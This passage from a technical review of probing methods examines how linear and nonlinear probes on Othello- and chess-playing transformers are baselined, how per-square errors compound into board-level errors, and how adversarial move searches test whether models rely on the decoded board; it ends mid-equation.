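Garg's results imply an unrounded placement floor of 0.804. The linear black/white probe scores 0.745, so its share of the accuracy that tracking flips would add is (0.745 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = −0.30. The share is negative because the probe reads the board less accurately than someone who knew who had placed each disc but ignored every flip. The nonlinear probe's share is (0.892 − 0.804) / 0.196, or 45 percent, and the linear mine/theirs probe's is 92 percent.

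The scores understate these differences because they include empty squares, which made up 46 percent of the squares in Garg's data. If the linear black/white probe classified every empty square correctly, it identified only about 53 percent of the discs, barely better than chance. The placement floor identified 64 percent of the discs, and the linear mine/theirs probe identified about 97 percent.

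### How firm these numbers are

The U of −0.30 compares a linear probe with a floor set by a more flexible classifier, which combines many small decision trees. With a linear classifier for both, the floor falls to 0.762 and U rises to −0.07, so most of the deficit came from using different kinds of classifier. The linear black/white probe still gives no evidence that the network tracks flips, but the mine/theirs result shows that it does. A U below zero can therefore result from the labels and the probe rather than from the network.

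The nonlinear probe's 45 percent underestimates what the network encodes. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes their accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues reported 98.7 percent for a nonlinear black/white probe on random games. With Garg's floor, that accuracy would give a U of about 0.93, close to the mine/theirs result. More data would probably not improve the linear black/white probe much, since it also reached only about 75 percent in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

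The floor also depends on which inputs count as simple. Garg says that a rule of thumb approximating flips would raise it. One such rule would count the later moves that landed in line with a disc, since each might have flipped it. If the rule reached 0.90, U for the linear mine/theirs probe would fall only to 0.86, but the nonlinear probe's 0.892 would be below the floor. A rule that simulated every flip would raise the floor to 1 and leave no headroom.

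The correct floor therefore depends on the question. The placement inputs are a sensible choice for testing whether the network tracks flips, because they include who played where but leave out the flipping rule. Testing whether the network applies the rule exactly would require a floor that includes good approximations to the rule. Garg recommends choosing the inputs in advance and reporting a series of increasingly rich floors, so readers can see how the conclusion changes.

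### Conditional probing

Subtracting a floor from a probe's score can underestimate how much a network stores about the board if it stores only what the simple inputs leave out. Suppose a network recorded whether each disc had flipped an odd number of times, but not who had placed it. A probe on its activations would be poor at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's, and might score below the placement floor. But the network's record, combined with who placed each disc, would be enough to work out the owner of every disc.

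Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, designed a method for such cases. They train one probe on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtract:

conditional gain = score(baseline + activations) − score(baseline)

Both probes receive the baseline, so the comparison doesn't penalize the network for discarding information the baseline supplies. The result still depends on the type of probe. In the example, a linear probe couldn't combine the two records, because ownership is the product of who placed the disc and whether it flipped an odd number of times.

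The method changed a finding about ELMo, the language network that Hewitt and Liang had probed with control tasks. With ordinary subtraction, information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditioning on the input word, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss was information that the word already supplied.

Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, with linear probes and the placement inputs as the baseline.

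| Labels | Placement inputs | Activations | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.001 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.180 |

The activations add nothing to a linear reading of black and white, but they supply almost all the information about mine and theirs that placement leaves out. The two methods agree here because the mine/theirs reading loses little of the information that placement provides. But conditional probing does not report the largest possible gain, so a gain of 0.18 is hard to judge without knowing that the maximum was about 0.19.

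### Comparing scores across datasets

Not knowing the ceiling on a probe's score matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers on simulated sets of 32 scientific studies, each with a reported effect and a sampling variance, to estimate the overall effect. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effects vary between studies, which isn't given in the input. Garg probed for the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on this variation, and then repeated the test on noisier studies.

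| Data | Floor | Probe R² | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the achievable R² on the noisier data, although its own R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest achievable R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisy studies provide less information about how much the true effects differ. Since the network's prediction error also rose twelvefold, the probe's lower R² could be mistaken for a breakdown in the network's internal representation. The conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and would also have wrongly suggested a breakdown.

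Differences in the floor can make raw scores misleading in the same way. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and obtained an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Simple measurements of how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced reached 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The model recovered 57 and 52 percent of the headroom, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw scores.

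In Othello the ceiling is always 1, but the floor changes during a game. Always answering "empty" is right on 86 percent of squares after move 5, when the board has 9 discs, but on only 8 percent after move 55, when it has 59. A probe tested mostly on openings will therefore look better than one tested mostly on endings, even if both read discs equally well.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks trained on different games. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares for a network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7 percent for one trained on random games. Expert players don't choose moves at random, so placement may predict colour better or worse in their games. Without knowing how well placement alone predicts colour in each dataset, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the networks.

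Chawla and colleagues faced a similar problem when scoring their networks' move predictions. On the usual logarithmic scale, a loss of 2.0 is about the best possible when seven moves are equally likely but very poor when only one move is legal. They therefore rescaled the loss for each position so that uniform guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Keeping the positions fixed

Another solution is to change the network's behaviour without changing the data. *Playing Dumb* does this with Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts the moves human players of a given rating would make. Maia-2 takes the board and the players' ratings as input, so Difan Jiao and colleagues could run the same network on the same positions at 11 skill settings. The floor and ceiling for each probe target are the same at every setting, so any difference in the scores has to come from how the network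 processes the position.

They trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. For each concept they used equal numbers of positions with and without it, so a constant guess scores 50 percent. The average accuracy was 96.0 percent after the first transformer block and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across skill settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting scored about 93 percent at the lowest, so the network encodes the concepts in much the same way across skill settings.

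The network's moves changed far more than its probe scores. On positions chosen because the lowest setting blunders and higher settings find the best move, move accuracy rose from 14.4 percent in the lowest group of ratings to 89.4 percent in the highest. Choosing positions this way guarantees a large gap, but the steady probe scores suggest that a loss of these concepts isn't the reason the network plays worse at lower ratings.

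The 96 percent figure is harder to interpret than its stability. Maia-2 receives the board as input, and 128 of the 172 concepts are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Every positive example has a piece of the right colour on that square, while many negative examples probably don't. A classifier that checked only for the piece might therefore score well above 50 percent. If it scored 90 percent, for example, the probes would recover only 60 percent of the remaining 10 points, and a variation of 0.57 points would be about 6 percent of those 10 points.

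Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the low-skill activations could support better moves. They retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. Accuracy in the lowest group rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. When they trained the layer only on activations from the highest skill setting, it still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest group. In a separate experiment without retraining, strengthening internal features associated with each concept raised accuracy to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for randomly chosen features.

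The retrained layer is in effect a probe for the best move, so it needs a baseline too. Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move deals with the concept, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece. A layer trained on threats to one square could therefore gain much of its accuracy by learning to capture there. Such a layer would do badly on other concepts, and the retrained layers did score below the original network on other concepts in all but the lowest rating group. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network's use of its knowledge is specific to each concept, but a learned preference for certain captures would produce the same pattern. The experiment with strengthened features is less open to this objection because it leaves the final layer unchanged.

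All 172 labels can be computed from the current board. Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out planning over several moves, so Maia-2 could retain these concepts at its lowest setting while looking fewer moves ahead.

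## How errors on single squares grow into errors about positions and plans

Claims about planning usually depend on several squares. For example, whether a knight wins a rook by attacking two pieces depends on the squares occupied by the knight, its two targets and any piece that could capture the knight. An error rate that looks negligible for one square can therefore matter for a whole position and for any plan that starts from it.

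### From squares to boards

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained a linear probe to label each square as blank or as one of the twelve kinds of chess piece. Over 10,000 games, it classified 99.2 percent of squares correctly. An error rate of 0.8 percent gives an average of 64 × 0.008 = 0.51 wrong squares per board. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of labeling a whole board correctly would be 0.992⁶⁴, or about 60 percent.

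The table repeats this calculation for other networks. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* is the paper that followed Karvonen's blog post. The last row comes from *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, in which Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained their own chess network.

| Network | Per-square accuracy (%) | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards if errors were independent (%) |
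|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, human games (post) | 98.0 | 1.28 | 27 |
| 16 layers, human games (post) | 98.6 | 0.90 | 41 |
| 16 layers, engine games (post) | 99.2 | 0.51 | 60 |
| 8 layers, human games (paper) | 99.1 | 0.58 | 56 |
| 16 layers, human games (paper) | 99.6 | 0.26 | 77 |
| 12 layers, human games (Davis and colleagues) | 95 | 3.2 | 4 |

For the 16-layer network trained on human games, per-square accuracy rose by one percentage point between the post and the paper. This raises the implied share of boards with every square correct from 41 to 77 percent.

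The average number of wrong squares doesn't depend on independence, because it is just the sum of the error rates on the 64 squares. Whole-board accuracy does depend on it:

whole-board accuracy = 1 − (average errors per board) / (average errors per board that has any)

At 99.2 percent accuracy per square, whole-board accuracy would be 48.8 percent if no board had more than one error, and about 74 percent if every faulty board had two. It would be 99.2 percent if the probe misread every square on a few boards and none on the rest. There is some reason to expect pairs of errors in chess, because a probe that leaves a moved piece on its old square gets both the old square and the new one wrong.

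Neither the post nor the paper gives whole-board accuracy, but *Chess-World-Model* has comparable figures for networks trained to output the position directly, without a probe. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights and move counters. The table compares the measured share of positions with every label correct to the highest share possible if errors were independent. For a given average accuracy, that share is highest when all the labels are equally accurate.

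| Transformer and test games | Per-label accuracy (%) | Perfect positions, independent errors (%) | Perfect positions, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, human games | 95.83 | at most 4 | 26.7 |
| 2 layers, human games | 99.45 | at most 66 | 74.4 |
| 2 layers, random games | 92.48 | at most 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 layers, random games | 99.05 | at most 49 | 59.5 |

Errors cluster in all four cases. On human games, the two-layer network made an average of 1.6 errors in each position it got wrong. If Chess-GPT's probe errors clustered to the same degree, 99.2 percent accuracy per square would give a whole-board accuracy of about 68 percent, compared with 60 percent if errors were independent. This is a rough estimate, since a probe's errors may cluster differently from those of a network trained on the labels.

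Errors also persist from move to move. The two-layer network got 74.4 percent of positions right in human games, and 11.9 percent of games right from start to finish. The games averaged 70 positions, so if errors in successive positions were independent, the network would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting every position right in a game of that length. A thousand positions from twenty games therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand positions from a thousand games. *Chess-World-Model* allows for this by resampling whole games to calculate its margins of error.

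### Where the errors fall

Some probe errors matter more than others. The Chess-GPT paper gives F1 scores for each kind of piece, though not for each square. In the 16-layer network, the lowest score is 0.983, for the opponent's king. If the probe misses that king as often as it reports one on the wrong square, it fails to find the king in about 1.7 percent of positions. Each such failure mislabels at most two of the 64 squares, but it makes any conclusion about whether the player can give check unreliable.

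The probes are also slightly less accurate on the opponent's pieces than on the player's own, except for pawns in the 16-layer network. This is possibly because the opponent has just moved, so the newest changes are mostly to the opponent's pieces. These small differences could matter for claims about look-ahead, because the opponent's replies depend on where those pieces stand.

Errors can also be broken down by stage of the game. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe can guess much of the board from the move number. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied it after the first layer of Chess-GPT, where linear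 probes find very little information about the board. The F1 score for reconstructing the board was still 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when they stopped counting pieces on their starting squares.

The linear probe relies much less on these easy squares. Excluding starting squares and blanks lowered its F1 score after the sixth layer only from 0.99 to 0.98. Karvonen also reports that leaving the first five moves out of the probe's training didn't change its accuracy.

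Davis and colleagues trained their probes on the last few tokens of each game, when more pieces have moved. This may explain part of the gap between their 95 percent and Chess-GPT's 98 to 99.6 percent. They also found that most of their network's illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promotion, which occurs in only a third of games. The average error rate over all positions can be low even when the rate in rare situations like this is high.

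Cao and colleagues plot Othello-GPT's probability of making an illegal move, which reaches 7.1 percent by move 58. Their main text presents this as the probability at each move, but their appendix defines it as the probability that an illegal move has occurred by that point. A cumulative probability tends to rise even if late moves are no harder than early ones, so the curve does not show that the network loses track of the board towards the end.

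### How one square changes legal moves, checks and forks

Suppose White has a king on e1, a pawn on e2 and a rook on b1. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8, and it is White's turn. The pawn shields the white king from the black rook, and White has 16 legal moves. If the probe reads e2 as empty and every other square correctly, White is in check on the decoded board, and the only legal moves are the king's moves to d1, d2, f1 and f2. The other 12 moves, including every rook move, are no longer legal.

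A single misread square can also hide a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A white knight on c7 attacks a black queen on e8 and a black rook on a8. If the probe reads a8 as empty, the decoded position contains no fork, even if the probe reads the knight and queen correctly.

The more squares a fact depends on, the more likely it is that the probe gets at least one of them wrong. If errors are independent and the probe is 99.2 percent accurate on each square, it would read all three squares of this fork correctly 97.6 percent of the time. A rook attacking a king from the other end of an open file involves eight squares, and the probe would read all of them correctly 93.8 percent of the time. These figures slightly understate how often the conclusion would be right, since some errors are harmless. If the probe reads the rook on a8 as a bishop, for example, the knight still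 attacks two pieces.

Karvonen and colleagues trained separate linear probes on Chess-GPT's activations for 15 such properties of the position, and six of the probes had F1 scores below 0.95. The table shows the scores for those six and four others, with the scores for a network with random weights.

| Property | F1, trained network | F1, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Player can capture the opponent's queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |
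| A pin (a piece cannot move without exposing its king) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Two pieces of the same type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Contents of each square | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
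| Player can still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The low scores don't show how accurately a program could find forks from a decoded board, because these probes didn't use one. A fork depends on a combination of pieces on different squares, and it can occur in many places. A weighted sum is poorly suited to detecting such combinations, just as it could not recover disc colour from ownership and turn in Othello. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Chess-GPT doesn't represent the six properties linearly, and leave open whether it represents them at all.

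The high scores also need careful interpretation. Standard chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the network can learn that the player is in check without working it out from the board. The castling probe scored 0.89 even with random weights, partly because castling has distinctive notation.

Probes for Othello are also less accurate on rules than on squares. Cao and colleagues' linear probe read about 99.4 percent of squares correctly, but another linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves 89.0 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). A third probe, which classified each move as legal or as breaking one of three rules, was right 77.6 percent of the time (chance is 25 percent). It did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, although occupancy is the easiest part of the board to decode. This is probably because it had to combine the latest move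 with what was on that square beforehand.

Forks and legal moves derived from a decoded board may therefore be less accurate than its individual squares. A researcher who needs them can apply the rules of the game to the decoded board and score the result, or train a probe to predict them directly and score its predictions.

### How unrelated errors weaken an effect

Researchers often use a probe to sort positions into two groups and then compare what the model does in each. For example, they might ask whether the model chooses a certain plan more often when the probe reports an enemy queen on d5. Two numbers describe how far they can trust the sorting:

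- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of positions marked 1 in which the fact is really true.
- **Negative predictive value (NPV):** the share of positions marked 0 in which the fact is really false.

Let a be the rate of the outcome when the fact is true, and b the rate when it is false. Suppose also that the probe's errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that among positions where the fact is true, the outcome is equally common whether or not the probe reads it correctly, and the same holds where the fact is false. Then

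rate among positions marked 1 = PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b

rate among positions marked 0 = (1 − NPV) × a + NPV × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (a − b)

The measured gap equals the true gap only if the probe makes no errors. If the probe's reading is unrelated to the fact, PPV and NPV add up to 1 and the measured gap is zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an enemy queen is on d5 in 1 percent of positions, and the probe reads that square correctly in 99.2 percent. In 0.4 percent of positions it misses the queen, and in another 0.4 percent it reports one that isn't there. The probe therefore reports a queen in 1 percent of all positions, but correctly in only 0.6 percent, so the PPV is 60 percent. The NPV is 99.6 percent. If the model chooses the plan in 70 percent of positions with the queen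 and 20 percent of those without, the true gap is 50 percentage points. The gap measured with the probe is (0.60 + 0.996 − 1) × 50, or about 30 points.

If the queen were on d5 in half of all positions and the errors stayed the same, PPV and NPV would both be 99.2 percent and the measured gap would be about 49 points. The loss therefore depends on both the probe's accuracy and how common the fact is, and a particular piece is rarely on a given square.

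The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a probe with an F1 score of 0.68 for forks would understate a gap. If forks occur in 5 percent of positions and the probe misses as many as it falsely reports, the PPV is 68 percent and the NPV about 98 percent, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as about 20.

Dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1 recovers the true gap if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The division also magnifies random error, and in the queen example it makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as large. PPV and NPV must be measured on the same kind of positions as the gap, because a PPV measured on ordinary games may be wrong for tactical puzzles.

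Probe errors that are unrelated to the outcome can hide an effect but not create one. A weak or absent link between a decoded fact and the model's play may therefore only mean that the probe is inaccurate.

### How related errors create an effect

Positions that are hard for a probe may also be hard for the model. In another invented example, half of 10,000 positions are simple and half are tactical. The probe is right in 99 percent of the simple positions and 90 percent of the tactical ones, while the model blunders in 2 percent of the simple positions and 20 percent of the tactical ones. Within each half, blunders are equally common whether the probe is right or wrong.

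| Positions | Probe wrong | Blunders | Probe right | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50 | 1 (2%) | 4,950 | 99 (2%) |
| Tactical | 500 | 100 (20%) | 4,500 | 900 (20%) |
| All | 550 | 101 (18.4%) | 9,450 | 999 (10.6%) |

Over all positions, the model blunders after 18.4 percent of wrong probe readings and 10.6 percent of right ones. The whole difference arises because 91 percent of the wrong readings come from tactical positions, compared with 48 percent of the right ones. It does not show that the model blunders because it has the board wrong, or that the probe has detected this. A larger sample would only make the false link look more certain, and the difference is already more than four standard errors from zero.

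This comparison also assumes that when the probe's output is wrong, the model itself represents the board incorrectly. Checking this requires separate tests that distinguish probe errors from model errors. Even a perfect test wouldn't remove the effect of difficulty, because models may also misrepresent hard positions more often.

The usual remedy is to stratify, which means comparing right and wrong readings only within groups of similar difficulty and then averaging the results. This works perfectly in this example, because the gap is zero in both halves, but it works much less well when the groups sort readings by difficulty only roughly.

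Suppose a difficulty rating puts 80 percent of tactical positions in a "hard" group and 80 percent of simple positions in an "easy" group. In the hard group, the model blunders after 19.6 percent of wrong readings and 16.1 percent of right ones. In the easy group, the figures are 14.9 and 5.3 percent. That gap is larger than the one before stratifying because the few tactical positions in the easy group produce most of its wrong readings. Stratifying by this rating reduces the gap only from 7.8 points to an average of 6.5.

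Choosing what to stratify by is also difficult. In *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models at chess, illegal moves made up 5.48 percent of responses when the board had at least 24 pieces, but only 1.60 percent when it had 12 or fewer. Grouped by number of legal moves, the rate was lowest, at 2.09 percent, for positions with 10 to 20, compared with 2.73 percent for fewer than 10 and 4.83 percent for 30 or more. Both variables predict errors, but neither is a simple scale of difficulty. Models and probes may also find different things hard, and a variable creates a false link between their errors only if it is related to both.

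Dividing positions by many variables at once leaves too few errors in each group to estimate a blunder rate reliably. Even the simple half of the example has only 50 wrong readings, with one blunder among them, so one more blunder would double the rate.

Matching can avoid some of these problems. Cao and colleagues call the move number "the strongest nuisance variable" in their Othello experiments, so for one experiment they took 40 cases at each of 25 move numbers. They also compared each move that flipped a disc with another legal move from the same position that left the disc alone. Everything before the move is then identical, including any source of difficulty the researchers hadn't thought to measure. This second kind of matching can't be used directly to compare positions where a probe is right with positions where it is wrong, because those are different positions.

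Keeping only the positions that a model solves, even as another way to control for difficulty, can create a new bias, because whether the model succeeds is partly a result of the process under study. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to select positions this way, as with the chess puzzles used to study Leela.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best move is obvious in half of all positions. Suppose also that the model looks ahead in half of the obvious positions and half of the others. The model solves a position if the best move is obvious or if it looks ahead.

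| | Share of all positions (%) | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, model looks ahead | 25 | Yes |
| Obvious, model doesn't look ahead | 25 | Yes |
| Not obvious, model looks ahead | 25 | Yes |
| Not obvious, model doesn't look ahead | 25 | No |

In the full set, the model looks ahead in half of the obvious positions and half of the others. Among the positions it solved, it looks ahead in half of the obvious ones and all of the others, so it appears to look ahead more often when it needs to. Keeping only the solved positions also raises the overall share with look-ahead from 50 to 67 percent. Even a perfect probe would give these misleading results, because the bias comes from discarding the positions in which the model failed.

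## Telling a probe's mistake from the model's mistake

A wrong square on a decoded board may come from a model error or a probe error. The model may also encode nothing definite about the square, in which case the probe's output is a guess. Probe accuracy can't separate these cases because it counts every mismatch with the true board the same way.

In Othello-GPT, it is sometimes clear whether a wrong board reading comes from the probe or the model. The network in *How High Is 0.6?* made a legal top prediction in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, and the linear mine/theirs probe read its board almost perfectly, so most of the linear black/white probe's mistakes came from the probe, not the network. A better place to look for model errors is just after a player misses a turn, which the list of moves doesn't mark. In those positions, the share of legal predictions fell from 99.94 to 98.67 percent,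 perhaps because the network sometimes lost track of whose turn it was.

Researchers train probes on labels from the true board, which adds to the difficulty. A probe learns to output the true board from any evidence in the activations, even if the model acts on something else. If a network always made the same mistake after a certain kind of capture, and its activations also encoded that capture, the probe could learn to correct the mistake.

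### What an illegal move can reveal

The model's moves are evidence that doesn't depend on the probe. If the model plays an illegal move, researchers can check whether that move would have been legal on the decoded board.

In the earlier Othello game C5, C6, if the probe misreads the white disc on D5 as black, D6 looks illegal and B7 and F3 look legal. The table assumes that the probe reads every other square correctly.

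| Probe's reading of D5 | Model's move | Legal on true board? | Legal on decoded board? | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (wrong) | B7 | No | Yes | Model error: the model encodes D5 as black | Coincidence |
| White (right) | B7 | No | No | The model misapplied the rules or didn't use this board | The model used a wrong board, and the probe found or computed the right one |
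| Black (wrong) | A1 | No | No | The model misapplied the rules | The model used another wrong board, which the probe missed |
| Black (wrong) | D6 | Yes | No | Probe error | The model chose D6 without using D5 |

When the probe is inaccurate, a model's illegal move may well be legal on the decoded board by coincidence, because each misread square can make several illegal moves appear legal. Researchers should therefore compare the model's illegal moves with randomly chosen illegal moves from the same positions. The comparison points to model errors only if the model's moves are legal on the decoded board more often than the random ones.

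Late in Othello games, a probe often decodes the board incorrectly while the network still predicts legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's highest-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and in some positions the probe never decoded the whole board correctly. The moves were still sometimes right earlier when the researchers required the probe to get only 90 percent of the squares right, or only the squares that made each legal move playable.

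They suggest two explanations. The network may skip computing the full board because simpler cues are enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty, or it may have learned those cues because it can't reliably compute the board. In both cases the wrong squares would come from the network, so a legal move doesn't prove that the probe made the mistake.

Another test checks how the model tracks one piece, without using a probe. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gives a chess model a game followed by the starting square of a piece that can move, then checks whether the model completes a legal move. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the prompt f1 refers to White's bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If a probe labeled f1 as a knight but the model completed the move with b5, the probe would probably be wrong. The test is less useful if the probe labeled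 f1 as empty, because the prompt itself shows that a piece is there.

### An attack on the probe

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity studied illegal moves on a large scale in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess transformers, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Each model had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the sets contained random games, and the others contained games by people or chess engines. Half of the models learned to predict the next token, and the rest learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal continuations. Within each half, some models were trained jointly with a linear board probe, which rewarded the network for making the board easy to read. On ordinary test games, the share of legal moves ranged from 94.65 to 99.98 percent across the models.

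Balogh and Jelasity then searched for legal games that would make the models break the rules. A program played White and the model replied for Black with its top prediction, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves. They compared five ways of choosing White's legal move:

- **Illegal-move attack:** the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.
- **Probe attack:** the move that maximises the board probe's loss.
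- **Unlikely-move attack:** the move the model considers least likely.
- **Random play:** any legal move.
- **Benign play:** the move the model considers most likely.

The illegal-move attack was the strongest, and made every model trained on random games fail in at least 97 percent of games. The probe attack was meant to test whether the models rely on the decoded board. If they do, positions that make the decoded board badly wrong should also lead to illegal moves. The attack increased the probe's errors. But the next-token model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess made an illegal move in only about 6 percent of games under this attack, compared with 28.7 percent in benign play. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the decoded board has only a weak causal link to the model's moves.

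These success rates also include errors other than illegal moves. Under benign play, the Lichess model made an illegal move in only 3.0 percent of games. In another 21.2 percent, it wrongly predicted that the game was over, possibly because 70 percent of its training games ended early, for example by resignation. Most of the gap between 6 and 28.7 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the board.

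The same problem affects the results for random games. The table gives the percentage of games in which each way of playing White led to any failure, and the percentage in which it led to an illegal move.

| Random games in training, objective | Any failure: random play | Any failure: benign play | Any failure: probe attack | Illegal move: random play | Illegal move: benign play | Illegal move: probe attack |
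|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, next token | 95.4 | 41.9 | 88.6 | 60.9 | 27.2 | 70.0 |
| 2 million, next token | 85.4 | 40.8 | 77.9 | 29.8 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10 million, next token | 67.3 | 17.2 | 54.1 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| 10 million, next token with joint probe | 69.9 | 19.2 | 52.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 14.5 |
| 10 million, all legal moves | 87.4 | 90.0 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 14.8 |

The probe attack did worse than random play against all 12 models trained on random games when every failure is counted. If only illegal moves are counted, it did better than random play against 11 of the 12, though by just 0.1 points in one case, and better than benign play against 9.

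Illegal moves and false endings together don't account for all the failures. In the last row of the table, random play succeeded in 87.4 percent of games, but only 6.2 percent involved illegal moves and 5.6 percent false endings. The rest were presumably outputs that aren't chess moves at all, which Balogh and Jelasity list as a separate type of error. Many of their models became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data, and random play tends to produce long games. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, random play averaged 106.5 moves per game, compared with 43.9 for the probe attack, so it gave that model many more chances to fail.

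The extra illegal moves under the probe attack don't prove that the models use the decoded board, because positions that are hard for a probe may also be hard for the model. If the attack hadn't increased illegal moves at all, that wouldn't have proved that the models don't use the board either. The attack searches for any position that the probe misreads, including positions that the model encodes correctly. If most of the added mistakes were of this kind, the model wouldn't be expected to play more illegal moves, even if it used the board.

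### Checking illegal moves against the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also measured how many of the illegal moves under the probe attack were legal on the decoded board. The table shows their results for the next-token models, next to the probes' accuracy on ordinary test games.

| Training games | Illegal moves legal on decoded board, separate probe (%) | Squares read correctly, separate probe (%) | Illegal moves legal on decoded board, joint probe (%) | Squares read correctly, joint probe (%) |
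|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 38.6 | 84.2 | 36.5 | 98.3 |
| 2 million random | 27.9 | 91.8 | 10.7 | 100.0 |
| 10 million random | 14.4 | 95.5 | 5.1 | 100.0 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 30.5 | 90.1 | 25.8 | 98.8 |
| 8 million engine | 18.1 | 96.4 | 3.4 | 100.0 |
| 16 million Lichess | 19.3 | 97.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 |

The paper defines this measure in two contradictory ways. The caption defines it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, while the main text defines it as the share that are illegal there too. The caption is almost certainly right. The joint probe for Lichess reads nearly every square correctly, so very few illegal moves should be legal on its decoded board, which fits the figure of 2.3 percent. The paper's conclusion that the decoded board matches the truth better than the model's moves do also requires the caption's definition.

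For the Lichess model with a separate probe, about 81 percent of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity take this as further evidence that the decoded board has little influence on the moves. But a model can use a correct board and still apply the rules badly. Of the error types they list, only moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly indicate a wrong board. A model with a perfect board could still choose a piece that couldn't legally move, or make one of a mixed group of errors that included jumping over pieces and castling illegally. These two types were among the most common in every model.

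The higher percentages are also weak evidence of model errors. The separate probe for the model trained on 500,000 random games gets an average of about ten squares per board wrong, even without an attack. With so many probe errors, a good share of illegal moves could be legal on the decoded board by chance.

In another comparison, Balogh and Jelasity took the model's predicted legal moves to be those it gave a probability of at least 1 percent. They compared this set with the legal moves on the true board and on the decoded board by dividing the number of moves in both sets by the number in either. For next-token models with joint probes, the true and decoded boards had nearly the same legal moves, but the model's set differed from both.

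This measure doesn't separate moves a model represents as illegal from moves it represents as bad. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a model trained on strong games gives at least 1 percent probability to only six moves, all legal. The agreement is 6/30, or 0.2, even if the model encodes the board perfectly. A low score is more informative for models trained on random games, where every legal move is equally likely.

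### What a probe at the last layer can miss

The most direct evidence that the probe and the model's moves are independent comes from gradients. An error's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity computed the gradients of the probe's error and the next-token prediction error at the last layer, then averaged the cosine similarity between them over 10,000 games. The average was between 0 and 0.034 for all 24 models, so the two gradients were almost perpendicular on average.

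For comparison, Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. With the 768 dimensions used here, the typical value would be about 0.029. Random values would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of games, so 0.034 probably reflects a real but very small overlap.

Perpendicular gradients at the last layer are nevertheless compatible with a model that uses the board. Suppose an early layer encodes whether a square is occupied as a number s, and a later layer uses s to compute u, the score for a move through that square. At the last layer, the activations contain both s and u. The probe reads s and the output step reads u, so the gradients are

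probe gradient = (a, 0)

move gradient = (0, b)

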